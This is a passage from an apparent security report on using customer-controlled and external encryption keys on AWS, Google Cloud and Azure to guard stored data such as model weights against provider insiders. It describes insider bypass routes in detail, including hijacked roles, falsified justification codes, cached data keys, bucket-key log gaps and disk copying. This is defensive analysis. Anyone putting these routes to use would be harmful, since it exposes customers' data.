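AWS's *Key stores* advises most customers against connecting CloudHSM to AWS KMS. It calls such arrangements "not more secure" than the shared service, on the grounds that no AWS employee can retrieve plaintext keys from either. That is reasonable for a lone insider but doesn't address collusion. AWS's practical objections are harder to dismiss, since the connected version is slower, has no guaranteed availability and is unsuitable for high-volume storage. Microsoft takes nearly the opposite view and promotes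 Managed HSM as the way to have full control over keys, though it recommends attaching external keys to it only where rules require them.

### When a storage service can use the HSM

Most customers want the provider's storage and database services to keep encrypting data for them, so those services need access to the HSM. On AWS, the customer creates an HSM user called kmsuser and gives its password to AWS KMS. According to AWS, KMS then logs in, changes the password, stores the new one in encrypted form and stays logged in while the connection lasts.

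Take again the file F, its data key D and the root key R, which is now in the customer's own CloudHSM cluster. Someone asks the storage service for F:

1. The storage service sends the encrypted data key, E_R(D), to AWS KMS.
2. AWS KMS checks the service's permission and forwards the request to the HSM as kmsuser.
3. The HSM decrypts D with R.
4. AWS KMS returns D to the storage service, which decrypts F.

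As with a shared key service, the storage service receives the data key D in plaintext. An engineer who can make the storage service read the file F can therefore get its contents once the service decrypts it, without an HSM password or any contact with the customer's administrators. The HSM cannot distinguish the engineer's request from any other request made through kmsuser, the account that the key service uses to log in to the HSM.

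Google's version has the same gap. When a Google storage service tries to use a key, Google Cloud checks the permissions of the service's own account, not those of the person using the service. The quorum doesn't help, because Google requires it for administering the cluster but not for ordinary decryptions.

The connection also gives some power back to the operators of AWS KMS. Anyone who took over the kmsuser session could use the HSM to decrypt data keys, but could not make it release R. The customer can stop further decryptions at any time by disconnecting AWS KMS.

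### When an application calls the HSM directly

With client-side encryption, storage services need no access to the HSM. The customer's application encrypts F under D, has the HSM encrypt D under R, and uploads both ciphertexts. The same engineer can make the storage service return the file, but only as ciphertext, and the service has no permission to have the HSM decrypt D.

How much this protects D also depends on the path between the application and the HSM. With CloudHSM, the connection is encrypted from the customer's software to the HSM, and AWS says it cannot read the traffic. With Managed HSM, the software that handles connections runs in the customer's enclave. Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM accepts requests only through Google's ordinary key service. Google Cloud says that service's servers forward the inputs and return the result. The servers therefore handle D in plaintext when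 an application asks for it. An operator who captured D there would still need the encrypted file.

Direct calls also take more work, and some services cannot use them. Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service, must decrypt records to search them, and AWS tells customers who want to protect RDS data with CloudHSM keys to connect through AWS KMS.

The machine running the application becomes the weak point. If it is a rented virtual machine, its memory usually contains the HSM password as well as the decrypted file. Someone who could read that memory and had a route into the customer's private network could keep using the HSM to decrypt other data keys until the customer changed the password.

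## AWS External Key Store

AWS External Key Store (XKS) lets customers keep their root key on equipment outside AWS while AWS's storage and database services continue to encrypt the data. With AWS CloudHSM, the customer decides who administers the root key, but the device that contains it is still in an AWS data centre. In its launch notice, AWS (2022) described XKS as a feature for customers who want to authorise and audit the use of their keys independently of AWS. AWS's services still receive data keys in plaintext, however, so the protection against insiders depends largely on whether the customer can recognise illegitimate requests.

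### The proxy and the key manager

AWS KMS, the key service, receives requests from storage and database services as usual. The external key is stored in an external key manager, which can be an HSM or a software product, on the customer's premises, in another data centre or in another company's cloud. The customer provides a proxy, a program that connects AWS KMS to the key manager. According to AWS's *External key stores*, AWS KMS never communicates with the key manager directly and cannot create, view or delete the keys in it. The proxy checks each request, translates it into the key manager's format and returns the answer.

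AWS publishes the proxy's specification, and companies such as Thales, Fortanix and HashiCorp sell compatible products. The specification defines four operations: reading a key's properties, encrypting, decrypting and reporting the system's health. None of them exports a key, so AWS KMS cannot request the external key itself.

The customer creates a key record in AWS KMS that points to one external key. Storage and database services use this record like any other customer-managed key.

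The proxy can also run on a virtual machine rented from AWS, which is convenient. However, the proxy needs credentials for the key manager, and an insider who read them from the machine's memory could probably use the external key without passing the customer's checks. A customer worried about host administrators has a good reason to run the proxy elsewhere.

### One encryption and one decryption

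Suppose the customer uploads the file F to S3, AWS's file storage service, and has chosen an external key to protect it:

1. S3 asks AWS KMS for a data key.
2. AWS KMS generates D and encrypts it with key material that exists only for this key record and stays in AWS's HSMs. The result is E_aws(D).
3. AWS KMS sends the proxy a signed request that contains E_aws(D) and the identifier of the external key.
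4. The proxy checks the signature and any rules the customer has set, then forwards the request to the key manager.
5. The key manager encrypts E_aws(D) with the external key and returns the result, C, through the proxy.
6. AWS KMS gives S3 both C and the plaintext D.
7. S3 encrypts F under D, destroys its plaintext copy of D and stores C beside the encrypted file.

AWS calls this double encryption. The stored data key is

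C = E_ext(E_aws(D))

To read the file, S3 sends C to AWS KMS, which forwards it to the proxy. According to AWS's *KMS keys in external key stores*, the key manager first removes the outer layer and returns E_aws(D), and then AWS KMS removes the inner layer. AWS KMS sends D to S3, which decrypts F.

### Why neither side can decrypt C alone

An insider who copied C and the encrypted file from S3's disks would need both keys to decrypt the file. Two colluding operators of AWS KMS could in principle recover AWS's key material, but they couldn't use it until someone removed the outer layer with the external key. With the external key alone, the customer can turn C into E_aws(D), which is still ciphertext. The same is true of a company that hosts the key manager for the customer, so its staff cannot read the data either.

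Double encryption also ties the customer to AWS. If someone deletes the key record in AWS KMS, the data is lost even if the external key is intact, because a new record that points to the same external key cannot decrypt the old ciphertext. In a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS product manager Kevin Lee said some customers had wanted XKS so that they could download encrypted backups and decrypt them outside AWS. He pointed out that S3 doesn't offer the encrypted file for download. It decrypts the file first and returns the plaintext over a secure connection.

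The protection of C ends when AWS KMS gives S3 the plaintext D, which S3 needs because it encrypts and decrypts the file itself. The alternative would be to send the whole file to the key manager, but the specification requires a proxy to accept only 4,300 bytes at a time, so a 10-gigabyte file would take more than two million requests.

Dark Reading's *Bring Your Own Key* similarly objects that when the customer's hardware stores the root key, the provider may still have access to the data keys. Fortanix, which sells key managers, tells customers that XKS allows them to bar AWS from "their keys and their data". This is accurate for the external keys but too strong for the data, which AWS's services decrypt whenever they work on it.

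Client-side encryption with an external key keeps the data key away from S3. However, AWS KMS still generates the data key and returns it to the client in plaintext, so this setup protects less against key-service operators than having the application call the customer's key manager directly.

### What a request to the proxy contains

Each request to encrypt or decrypt includes information about its origin. The table takes its fields from AWS's proxy specification and gives a possible rule for each.

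| Field | Content | A rule the customer could set |
|---|---|---|
| Calling principal | The AWS user, role or service that called AWS KMS | The upload role may encrypt but not decrypt |
| KMS key | The key record, with its account and region | Only keys from one region may be used |
| Operation | The AWS KMS operation that caused the request | Refuse to re-encrypt data keys under other keys |
| Service (optional) | The AWS service that made the call on a customer's behalf | A role may decrypt only through the disk service |
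| Source network (optional) | The private network and endpoint the call came through | Refuse calls from unfamiliar networks |
| Request identifier | A number that also appears in AWS's own log | None, but it lets the customer match the two logs |

AWS's *Control access to your external key store* suggests rules like the first and fourth, but they are optional. A proxy may check only the signature and forward every request that passes.

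Because the proxy is the customer's own program, it can also apply conditions unrelated to these fields. An AI developer who starts model servers only during planned deployments could have the proxy refuse decryption at all other times. An AWS engineer who tried to decrypt the stored weights outside a planned deployment would then fail and leave an entry in the developer's log, unless AWS already had the data key in memory. However, if a server failed between deployments, its replacement could not start.

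Rules are less precise when an AWS service makes the call itself, because the principal field then contains the name of the service, such as "ec2.amazonaws.com", or only "AWS Internal". Customers who refuse these requests risk breaking the service, but the label they would be approving could cover many programs and employees. The specification has no field for the employee's name or the purpose of the access, although Google's external-key service supplies a stated reason.

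### The proxy authenticates AWS KMS and nobody else

AWS KMS uses a secret it shares with the proxy to compute a signature for each request. The proxy repeats the calculation and compares the results. The signature covers the whole request, so someone on the network cannot change the caller's name. AWS advises that proxies reject requests more than five minutes old, which limits how long a recorded request can be reused.

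A valid signature shows that the sender had the secret, but not that the named principal requested anything. AWS writes in the specification that it does not expect the proxy to validate the accompanying information beyond checking the signature, and the proxy would have no independent way to do so. The specification also has no field for the cryptographic proof of authorisation that AWS says its services must present. The key manager therefore authenticates the provider but has to rely on it to identify who is behind a request.

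The central weakness of XKS as a defence against insiders is that a request caused by an insider can look like a legitimate one. Suppose an AWS employee obtained a session for the role that a developer uses to load model weights, and asked S3 for the file. AWS KMS would name that role as the principal, give the operation as Decrypt and sign the request. All of this information would be correct, and the request could be identical to one the developer made the day before, apart from the time and the request identifier. A service engineer who could make S3 read the file during maintenance would cause a request under a label that the customer's rules probably already allow. An operator who altered the software on AWS KMS's web-facing hosts could presumably put any principal in the request.

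AWS's internal controls may well make all of these attacks very difficult, and an external key does not weaken those controls. But a customer who adopts XKS to avoid depending on AWS's controls still depends on them to prevent these attacks.

The shared secret is another target because anyone who has it can make successful calls to the proxy. AWS KMS stores it encrypted but needs the plaintext to sign requests. A thief would also need a network route to the proxy and a way to make AWS's HSMs remove the inner layer of encryption.

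Customers could previously require a second proof of identity through mutual TLS, in which AWS KMS presented its own certificate. This ended because Google changed Chrome's rules for certificate authorities. Since 15 June 2026, a proxy that requires mutual TLS cannot communicate with AWS KMS, and AWS tells customers to rely on the signature. Customers who connect through a private network in AWS can still restrict who can connect to the proxy, but AWS enforces that restriction.

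The proxy's log is more useful because AWS staff cannot edit it, provided the customer stores it outside AWS. Each entry can include the request identifier, which also appears in CloudTrail, the activity log that AWS gives its customers. A decryption that appears in the proxy's log but not in CloudTrail would be evidence that someone had bypassed AWS's logging. Matching entries show that AWS recorded a call, but not whether the customer or an insider using the customer's role made it. AWS therefore slightly overstates what this comparison can prove when it says customers can verify that every request began with a call they initiated, directly or through an AWS service.

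### Revocation and an attached disk

AWS describes the proxy as a "kill switch". A customer can make new requests fail by turning it off, disabling the external key or disconnecting the key store, but data keys that AWS's services already have in memory continue to work.

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* illustrates the delay with Amazon EBS, which supplies virtual disks, and Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines. Suppose a developer stores model weights on an EBS disk and attaches it to an EC2 machine on Monday. EC2 obtains permission to use the KMS key and sends the encrypted data key to AWS KMS. With an external key, the proxy removes the outer layer at AWS KMS's request, then AWS KMS removes the inner layer and sends D to EC2. EC2 keeps D in its Nitro hardware, which uses it to encrypt and decrypt all data passing between the machine and the disk.

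On Wednesday, the developer suspects an insider and disables the external key. The running machine can still read the whole disk, because each read uses the copy of D in the Nitro hardware and involves neither AWS KMS nor the proxy. On Friday, the developer detaches the disk and EBS removes D from the hardware. The next attempt to attach the disk fails, because AWS KMS can no longer decrypt C.

AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* therefore recommends detaching the disk before making the key unusable. If the developer does not detach it, D could stay in the hardware for months. Even if the developer follows the recommended order, they have to trust AWS to remove D. Detaching the disk also has no effect on weights already loaded into the memory of a server or accelerator.

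### S3's short-lived bucket keys

By default, S3 calls AWS KMS each time someone reads a file protected by a customer's key. Customers can reduce these calls by turning on S3 Bucket Keys. AWS KMS then supplies a key for a whole bucket (a container for files). S3 keeps this key for a limited time and uses it to produce the data keys for individual files. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* says this cuts the cost of requests to AWS KMS by up to 99 percent.

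While S3 has the bucket key, further reads that use it do not reach AWS KMS or, therefore, the customer's proxy. AWS also does not check them against the key's policy. AWS says this period lasts a few minutes. That is a short delay for revocation but a more serious gap in the log, because copying every file under the same bucket key could leave the same single entry as reading one file. S3 obtains a bucket key at least once for each requester, so a role that has not used the key before would trigger a request to the proxy, but an insider using a role that had just read from the bucket might not.

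A customer who wants a separate decision for each file can leave the feature off, but large collections are then slow to read. By default, all the keys in an external key store share a limit of 1,800 requests per second. At one request per file, reading a million files would take at least nine minutes, and reading a billion would take more than six days. AWS will raise the limit for customers who can show that their equipment can handle more requests.

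Caching times for AWS's other services range from 5 minutes to 24 hours. A customer who plans to use the kill switch in an emergency needs to know the caching time for each service that handles important data.

### Copies that revocation cannot recall

Disabling an external key, like disabling any root key, does not recall plaintext or data keys that an insider has already copied. It also does not affect copies encrypted under a different root key. AWS users can create a new disk from a snapshot of an encrypted disk and choose a different key for the new disk. AWS KMS generates a new data key for the new disk and encrypts that data key under the chosen key. If the chosen key is an ordinary AWS KMS key, the new disk does not depend on the external key.

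The ReEncrypt operation can do the same for a single data key. AWS KMS decrypts the data key with one root key and encrypts it with another, so the plaintext stays inside AWS KMS. The proxy can block this because the request includes the operation's name. Copying a disk may be harder to block, since the request could look like an ordinary decryption for a disk the customer is attaching. AWS permissions can limit who makes copies, but their reliability depends on the AWS controls that enforce them.

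### Timeouts, outages and lost keys

With an external key, every decryption that AWS has not cached depends on the customer's network, proxy and key manager. AWS KMS waits 250 milliseconds for an answer, tries once more and then reports a failure. AWS advises a network round trip of no more than 35 milliseconds between its data centre and the customer's. A new connection can need one round trip to open it, another to set up encryption and a third for the request. At 35 milliseconds each, these leave 145 of the 250 milliseconds for the proxy and key manager, while at 80 milliseconds each they would leave 10.

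If the proxy stops responding, services that need the key stop working. Customers cannot start an EC2 machine from a disk that the key protects, store or retrieve the affected files in S3, or connect to the affected databases. Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, also stops. In AWS's launch post, a product manager compares XKS to "running your own tunnel to oxygen".

AWS promises 99.999 percent availability for keys in its standard key store, which allows about 26 seconds of downtime in a 30-day month. It makes no such promise for external keys and excludes them from the availability guarantees of the services that use them.

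The external key must be a 256-bit symmetric AES key. XKS does not support the asymmetric keys used for digital signatures, or keys that work in several AWS regions. Customers cannot convert an existing AWS KMS key into an external one, so they have to create a new key and re-encrypt their data under it. AWS charges $1 a month for either kind of key, but customers who use an external key also have to buy and run the key manager.

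Either side can lose the data. If the customer permanently loses the external key, nobody can decrypt anything that depended on it. A damaged copy of C would do the same to the files encrypted under that data key. To reduce this risk, the specification includes an optional check in which the proxy decrypts what it has just encrypted before the AWS service discards its plaintext copy of D.

These drawbacks are much smaller for some uses than for others. AWS says external key stores are suitable for jobs that make few key requests, such as encrypting EBS disks, and must not be used for data analytics or high-volume work in S3. Serving a model from an attached disk could be suitable, because the machine may need the key only when someone attaches the disk. Training on millions of separately encrypted files would require too many key requests.

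### AWS's advice and the case for independent refusal

AWS has discouraged customers from using this feature since launch. In 2022, it expected only a small percentage of customers to turn it on, and its current documentation says external key stores "are not recommended" unless a customer has an explicit and unchangeable requirement to keep keys outside AWS. In the same 2025 talk, Lee said customers should "ideally never" use XKS.

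Besides citing cost, AWS repeats the argument it makes about CloudHSM, that its standard key store is just as secure. Lee added that customers who want to be able to withdraw a key can import one into AWS KMS and delete it later.

The first reason assumes that AWS's controls work as AWS describes. If they do, an external key adds little security, but some customers want protection in case they do not. XKS provides some protection against colluding key-service operators, because the customer could refuse their requests or at least record them. XKS also gives customers a stronger way to withdraw access. A customer who deletes an imported key has to trust AWS to erase its copy, whereas AWS never has a copy of the external key, and the customer can disable it on their own equipment.

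AWS's case is stronger when the threat is a service engineer or a host administrator, because neither needs a root key to reach decrypted data. For most customers, slightly better protection against key-service operators probably does not justify the risk of an outage. The trade-off is even worse for a customer whose proxy approves every request and whose staff never read its log.

The feature makes most sense for data that AWS's services rarely need to read. For example, a developer could store a retired model's weights under an external key and leave the key disabled for months. Once any cached data keys had expired, AWS's staff could not decrypt the files during that time, even with requests that looked legitimate, and a proxy outage would not interrupt anything. Encrypting the weights before uploading them would protect them at least as well, but with an external key, AWS's services could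 read the files again as soon as the developer enabled the key, without any change to the developer's software.

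## Google Cloud External Key Manager and Key Access Justifications

Google Cloud External Key Manager (Cloud EKM), like AWS External Key Store, lets a customer keep a root key outside the provider while the provider's services encrypt and decrypt the data. With Key Access Justifications, Google can also attach a code to each request giving the reason for using the key, such as the customer's own access, a support case or a legal order. The customer can accept or refuse requests based on the reason, which could block a service engineer's request that an AWS customer's proxy would probably approve. However, Google's own systems write the codes, and an employee who can reach data that a service has already decrypted doesn't need the key.

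### Supported partners and connections

Google, unlike AWS, connects only to key managers from partners it supports. *Key Access Justifications* (Valente, 2019), the Google post that announced the feature, listed five partners: Equinix, Fortanix, Ionic, Thales and Unbound. A customer also needs a support contract with the partner, because Google's support staff cannot directly fix faults in the partner's system.

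According to Google Cloud, a Cloud EKM key for encryption has three parts: external key material, which stays in the partner's system; a web address or path where Google sends requests; and internal key material, which Google's key service holds and uses to add its own layer of encryption. Decryption therefore needs both the external and internal key material, as it does with AWS. Cloud EKM also supports asymmetric signing keys, which AWS External Key Store does not.

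Google is less discouraging than AWS about using external keys. It lists nearly 60 compatible services, including BigQuery and its AI platform Vertex AI, though it suggests keys held in Google's own systems for applications that cannot tolerate delays or outages.

Requests can travel over the internet or through a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside Google Cloud. The VPC connection works only with keys in a single region, while the internet connection also works with keys in some groups of regions.

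An "external" key can be within physical reach of Google's staff. Customers can connect Cloud EKM to HSMs they own in Bare Metal Rack HSM, where people with physical access to Google's racks can touch the devices.

### What Google can change in the partner's system

Under manual management, the customer creates a key in the partner's system, gives a Google Cloud project permission to use it, and then records the key's address in Google's key service. To rotate or destroy the key, the customer must make changes in both systems. Every key that Google reaches over the internet is managed this way.

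A customer with a private connection and a compatible partner can choose coordinated management instead. The customer authorises Google's service account to work in a "crypto space", an area of the partner's system that holds the customer's keys. When the customer creates a key in Google Cloud, Google sends a request to the partner's system, which generates the key material, keeps it and returns only its path.

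Google can ask the partner's system to create, rotate and destroy keys, but only with the customer's explicit permission. Google cannot obtain the key material or change the partner system's permissions or its rules about acceptable reasons. If the customer withdraws Google's permissions, these requests fail.

A Google insider who misused the power to create or rotate keys would not gain access to old data. Coordinated management adds little to the risk from key destruction. When a key's waiting period ends, Google destroys its internal key material and asks the partner to destroy the external part. The data is unreadable once the internal material is gone, even if the partner never destroys its part. An insider able to destroy Google's part could therefore do the same damage to a manually managed key.

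### The origin of Key Access Justifications

In the October 2022 GCP Podcast episode *Assured Workloads with Key Access Justifications with Bryce Buffaloe and Seth Denney*, Buffaloe, a Google product manager, said Google had created Key Access Justifications for a large German bank worried about changes in data-privacy rules. He said many customers had thought an external key manager was enough, but when he asked how they planned to stop the provider from decrypting something, the only answer was to unplug the key manager and accept an outage. A reason code lets the customer refuse a support engineer's request without also refusing requests from their own applications.

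The feature works only with Assured Workloads, Google's service for customers with regulatory requirements. The customer creates a folder for their projects and chooses a "control package", which can restrict where Google stores and processes data. According to Google Cloud's service terms, customers can also use Assured Workloads to prevent Google personnel outside a chosen region from accessing their data. This reduces the number of possible insiders regardless of what the customer decides about reason codes.

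Google turns on Key Access Justifications by default in new folders whose package includes it. In September 2025, Google Cloud warned that activation could take up to 24 hours with an external key manager and advised customers not to refuse requests in production during that time. A developer could wait a day before storing model weights in the folder.

### The reason codes

Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines twelve codes. The last column of the table shows the result of applying a strict example policy that accepts only the customer's own access and Google's automated operations.

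| Code | When Google sends it | Example policy |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer's account uses data it has permission to use | Allow |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Google's systems index, restructure, cache or back up data | Allow |
| MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer's account uses data within seven days of certain interventions by Google | Refuse |
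| MODIFIED_GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Google's systems work on data within the same seven days | Refuse |
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Google handles a support case that the customer opened | Refuse |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google's staff debug a problem, repair storage or offer proactive support | Refuse |
| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Google's staff investigate a suspected outage or recover from one | Refuse |
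| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google investigates security, fraud, abuse or compliance | Refuse |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google responds to a legal request or legal process | Refuse |
| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | A technical fault prevents a more precise code, or a service does not support the feature | Refuse |
| REASON_NOT_EXPECTED | A service involved in the request has not fully adopted the feature | Refuse |
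| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | No reason is available, perhaps because of a bug or a brief error | Refuse |

If a request has no reason field, Key Access Justifications is off. Some partners' logs show REASON_UNSPECIFIED as an empty field, so a customer reading the log has to distinguish an empty field from a missing one.

Google's justification codes separate automated work from human work less clearly than their names suggest. Denney, the feature's technical lead, told the GCP Podcast that the system operations a customer can allow are entirely outside human influence. Google's definition of the system-operation code includes backups for disaster recovery, but Google Cloud also lists backups among the reasons an employee might start an operation that uses a customer's key. A backup that an employee started might carry the production-alert code, which also covers backup and recovery, but Google's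 definitions allow either code.

### The seven-day warning

The two MODIFIED_ codes address the risk that a Google insider impersonates the customer. Google's administrators can reset the root-access account of a customer's organisation, presumably to help customers who have lost access. A malicious administrator might use this power to sign in as the customer and read data with the customer's permissions. Without the MODIFIED_ codes, the key manager would receive CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS, which every working policy has to accept.

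Google therefore sends the MODIFIED_ version of the code for seven days after such a reset, or after one of its emergency access operations has touched anything in the same project or folder. AWS's proxy specification has no equivalent field, so an AWS customer would have to learn of such an event another way.

The warning also applies to the customer's genuine requests. If a developer refuses both MODIFIED_ codes, a legitimate reset could block all use of the key for a week. Model servers that have already loaded their weights could keep running, but a server that crashed could not reload them. The developer could refuse the codes at first, confirm with Google why they appeared, and then accept them until the week ends. Accepting them permanently would avoid the interruption but leave only a warning in the log.

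An insider could also wait until the eighth day. A request from the hijacked account would then carry the ordinary code again, unless someone at the customer had noticed the reset and recovered the account.

### Who enforces the policy

With an external key, the partner's key manager can enforce the policy. Google sends the encrypted data key and the reason code, and the key manager either performs the operation or refuses. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* names Fortanix and Thales as the partners that support this. Google's audit log also records the reason, but only after the operation has finished, so the log cannot be used to block it.

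A compatible key manager may have a policy that refuses nothing. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*, written for an older version of its product, gives a default policy that allows all clients and all supported reasons. A customer who kept those settings would have a log of Google's reasons but would approve a support engineer's requests along with everyone else's.

Google also offers a version for keys it stores itself, in which its own key service checks the reason. Google Cloud's *Configure Key Access Justifications with Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM* limits this version to the Assured Workloads package for Japan. This version does not need an outside company or add another system that can fail. But an insider who could alter Google's key service might be able to skip the check as well as falsify the reason code. With an external key, the same insider would still need the partner's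 system to approve the request.

The policy is also easier to change when Google holds the key. Anyone with the customer's Cloud KMS Admin role can edit or remove it, including a thief using an administrator's credentials. Customers who set a default policy for a whole organisation may also leave their older keys uncovered, because the default applies only to new keys, according to Google Cloud's *Set default Key Access Justifications policy*.

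### Keys that a sovereign partner manages

Some customers pay another company to run the key manager. Google calls this partner-managed EKM and intends it for organisations that must satisfy national rules about control over data. The partner creates and manages the external keys and sets up the project and the connection in Google Cloud, using coordinated management. T-Systems launched the first such offering, in Germany, in October 2022. Google now calls the wider product Data Boundary by Partners.

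Under this arrangement, the partner, which does not employ Google's staff, decides whether to approve each request. A Google engineer who wanted to read stored data for an unapproved reason would have to get someone at the partner to loosen the policy or get Google's systems to send a false code. The partner's employees still cannot decrypt the data by themselves, but they could refuse legitimate requests or destroy the external key.

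Under Google Cloud's terms, the customer authorises Google to share support-case details, contact information, logs, billing information and configuration data with the partner, and Google is not responsible for how the partner handles them.

Customers should ask which codes the partner refuses. Denney said the default was "to not impact or restrict the customer workloads in any way". A policy designed to avoid every interruption would probably have to accept several of the codes that Google's employees generate. Customers can ask for stricter rules, but the partner's staff apply them.

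### A week under the example policy

Suppose an AI developer stores a file of model weights, F, in Google Cloud Storage. An external key protects F's data key, D, and the developer runs the key manager with the example policy.

On Monday, the developer's deployment program requests F. Cloud Storage needs D, so Google's key service sends the encrypted data key to the key manager with the code CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS. The key manager accepts the request, and Cloud Storage decrypts F and sends the weights to the program.

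On Tuesday, a Google engineer investigating damaged storage tries to open the same file. If Cloud Storage no longer has D in memory, Google has to request it again, this time with the justification GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE. The key manager denies the request, so the engineer has only ciphertext, and the developer has a record of the attempt. The request would be denied whether the engineer was trying to save the weights or using a real repair as an excuse to copy them.

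On Wednesday, Google receives a court order for the developer's data. It asks for D with the justification code THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST, and the key manager refuses again. Google could presumably still hand over the encrypted file. Buffaloe presented this power to refuse as a main attraction for European customers who worry about foreign governments. The same code applies when the customer's own legal process requires Google to access the data, so a developer suing to recover files might need to relax the rule.

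These refusals have different costs:

- **Support cases.** Google says that support cases rarely require access to sensitive customer information and that frontline support staff do not have such access. Refusing CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT should therefore cause few problems.
- **Repairs.** Refusing GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE reduces reliability and makes it harder for Google to recover from outages. The developer needs another copy of the weights in case Google cannot repair this one.
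- **Ordinary use.** Refusing either of the two codes that the example allows makes the service unavailable.

Google's terms for the partner-run version also say that it is not responsible for failures caused by a refusal.

The policy is most useful against service engineers who work through Google's normal support and repair tools, a group that AWS External Key Store does little to stop. The policy doesn't help against someone who has stolen the developer's credentials, because their requests look like the developer's own. It also doesn't stop host administrators or people with physical access.

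With Access Approval, customers can also have a person decide whether to approve Google employees' access to their data. If the customer signs approvals with their own key, the reason-code policy applies to that key too, so Google can process an approval only if the policy accepts the reason for the access. A developer who wants to give one support engineer access may therefore have to change a policy as well as sign the approval.

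Google's engineers can bypass Access Approval during an outage, but an external key manager set to reject the justification code for outage work would still prevent new decryptions. The external policy therefore protects stored weights better, but it makes recovery slower.

### Google's promises about accurate codes

Like an AWS customer's proxy, the key manager has to rely on the provider's information about each request. But Google promises in its service terms for Data Boundary by Partners that it "will transmit an accurate justification" for each request to decrypt customer data.

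The promise covers only supported services that are generally available, meaning Google has finished testing them and released them for normal use. It is subject to any terms Google has agreed with the partner. The same document's section on Assured Workloads does not include this promise. A developer that runs its own key manager, without a sovereign partner, should therefore ask Google to put the promise in their contract.

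In 2019, Valente had described a broader commitment to protect "the integrity of our controls and the justifications". Valente concluded from this commitment and the external key that Google could not decrypt stored data without the customer's approval. This describes the mechanism fairly, because Google cannot remove the outer layer by itself, but the approval is usually automatic. If an insider could make Google's systems send CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS for an employee's request, the key manager would approve it within moments, without anyone at the customer making a decision.

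According to Denney, some customers trust nothing about the provider and want to isolate their work cryptographically, while others trust Google as a company and the software it writes, but not its individual employees. Key Access Justifications suits the second group because it uses Google's software to identify what Google's employees are doing. It is only as reliable as that software and the controls on who can change it.

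Denney cited extensive automated validation and monitoring as evidence for the software, and said that partners could audit Google and ask difficult questions. Thales, for example, had held extensive discussions with Google to examine the product. A partner with its own reputation at stake is a better check than Google's assurance alone, although Thales also sells a product that depends on the feature. Denney did not give results from those examinations or say whether anyone had tried to produce a false code.

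A contractual promise also helps only if the customer can discover that Google has broken it. The developer can compare the key manager's log with their own deployment records. If the weights should have loaded once on Monday, a second CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS request at three in the morning needs an explanation. This works well for a file the developer rarely opens, but in a busy database with thousands of legitimate requests an hour, one false code would be very hard to find.

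Falsifying a justification code probably requires an insider to change Google's software, which is harder and more likely to be noticed than misusing a support tool. The feature therefore offers real protection against an ordinary employee, but much less against a skilled one who controls the systems that assign the codes.

### The code that Google advises customers to allow

CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING is a problem for the example policy even if Google's software works as intended. Google sends this code when an internal technical fault prevents it from sending a more precise one. The actual reason may be the customer's own access or an automated operation, but it may also be support that the customer requested or "Google-initiated support access to protect system reliability". Google recommends that customers allow the code because refusing it could cause an outage.

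A developer who follows that advice may give access to the support engineer they meant to exclude. The engineer's request would normally carry a support code, and the key manager would refuse it. During a fault, the same request could carry the broader code and be approved. An insider would have to wait for such a fault or cause one, and Google says it will immediately work to fix any that occur. But faults are also when engineers have the most plausible reasons to look at customers' data.

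Google's definition of the broader code does not cover fraud reviews or legal requests during a fault. Following Google's advice is therefore less risky for a customer worried mainly about governments than for one worried mainly about engineers.

For stored model weights, refusing the code is probably better. The developer needs the key only when loading the weights, so a fault matters only if it coincides with a deployment or restart. If it does, the developer could confirm that the request is theirs and temporarily accept the code. Refusing the code would be much more disruptive for a company whose database has to answer customers all day.

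Services that do not support the feature create a more lasting gap. Google Cloud's *Supported services* tells customers who use one to accept the workflow-servicing code, REASON_NOT_EXPECTED and REASON_UNSPECIFIED, or risk outages. This applies even if the unsupported service stores none of the encrypted data and only helps another service answer a request. Google can reliably produce a reason only if every service in the chain fully supports the feature. A developer could write a careful policy for Cloud Storage and then have to weaken it because of one experimental service elsewhere in the system.

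### Decrypted data and exempted features

Key Access Justifications governs only the transition from data at rest to data in use. If a program had held the decrypted weights in memory since Monday and an engineer could inspect it on Tuesday, Google would not need to contact the key manager, and the log would contain only Monday's legitimate request.

The feature also has exemptions for data that the customer might think it covers. Google Cloud's current overview still exempts some features of Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, and Persistent Disk, which supplies their disks, when customers use them with customer-managed keys. The September 2025 version listed three:

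- **Local SSDs** are fast disks attached directly to the server that runs the virtual machine. A developer who copies weights there to load them faster creates a copy that the policy does not protect.
- **Automatic restart** starts a virtual machine again after a failure. The restart may need the disk's key, but the developer cannot count on receiving a reason for that use.
- **Machine image operations** save or copy a virtual machine together with its disks. An image of a model server could include the weights, which makes this the most worrying exemption for a developer concerned about theft.

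Google's overview does not explain whether an exempt operation reaches the key manager without a reason or bypasses it. If the request reaches the key manager, a policy that refuses requests without a reason could stop it. If it bypasses the key manager, the developer has to rely on Google's own permissions to limit who can make machine images. The developer can then avoid the first exemption by keeping weights off local SSDs.

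## External keys for Azure, and Microsoft's Double Key Encryption

Microsoft introduced external keys for Azure several years after AWS and Google introduced similar services, and it still advises most customers not to use them. The customer's key manager probably receives less information about each request than it would with AWS or Google, so an external key does little to stop a service engineer from accessing the data. For Office documents, Microsoft has a separate product, Double Key Encryption, which keeps the text off Microsoft's servers but disables most features that need to read it.

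### From warning to general availability

In guidance for Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty, the forerunner of its current sovereign cloud, Microsoft warned that an HSM outside Azure "can introduce new risks at the identity, network, and software layers". It also warned that requests could be slower and that the HSM might lack soft-delete, which lets a customer recover a deleted key for a limited time.

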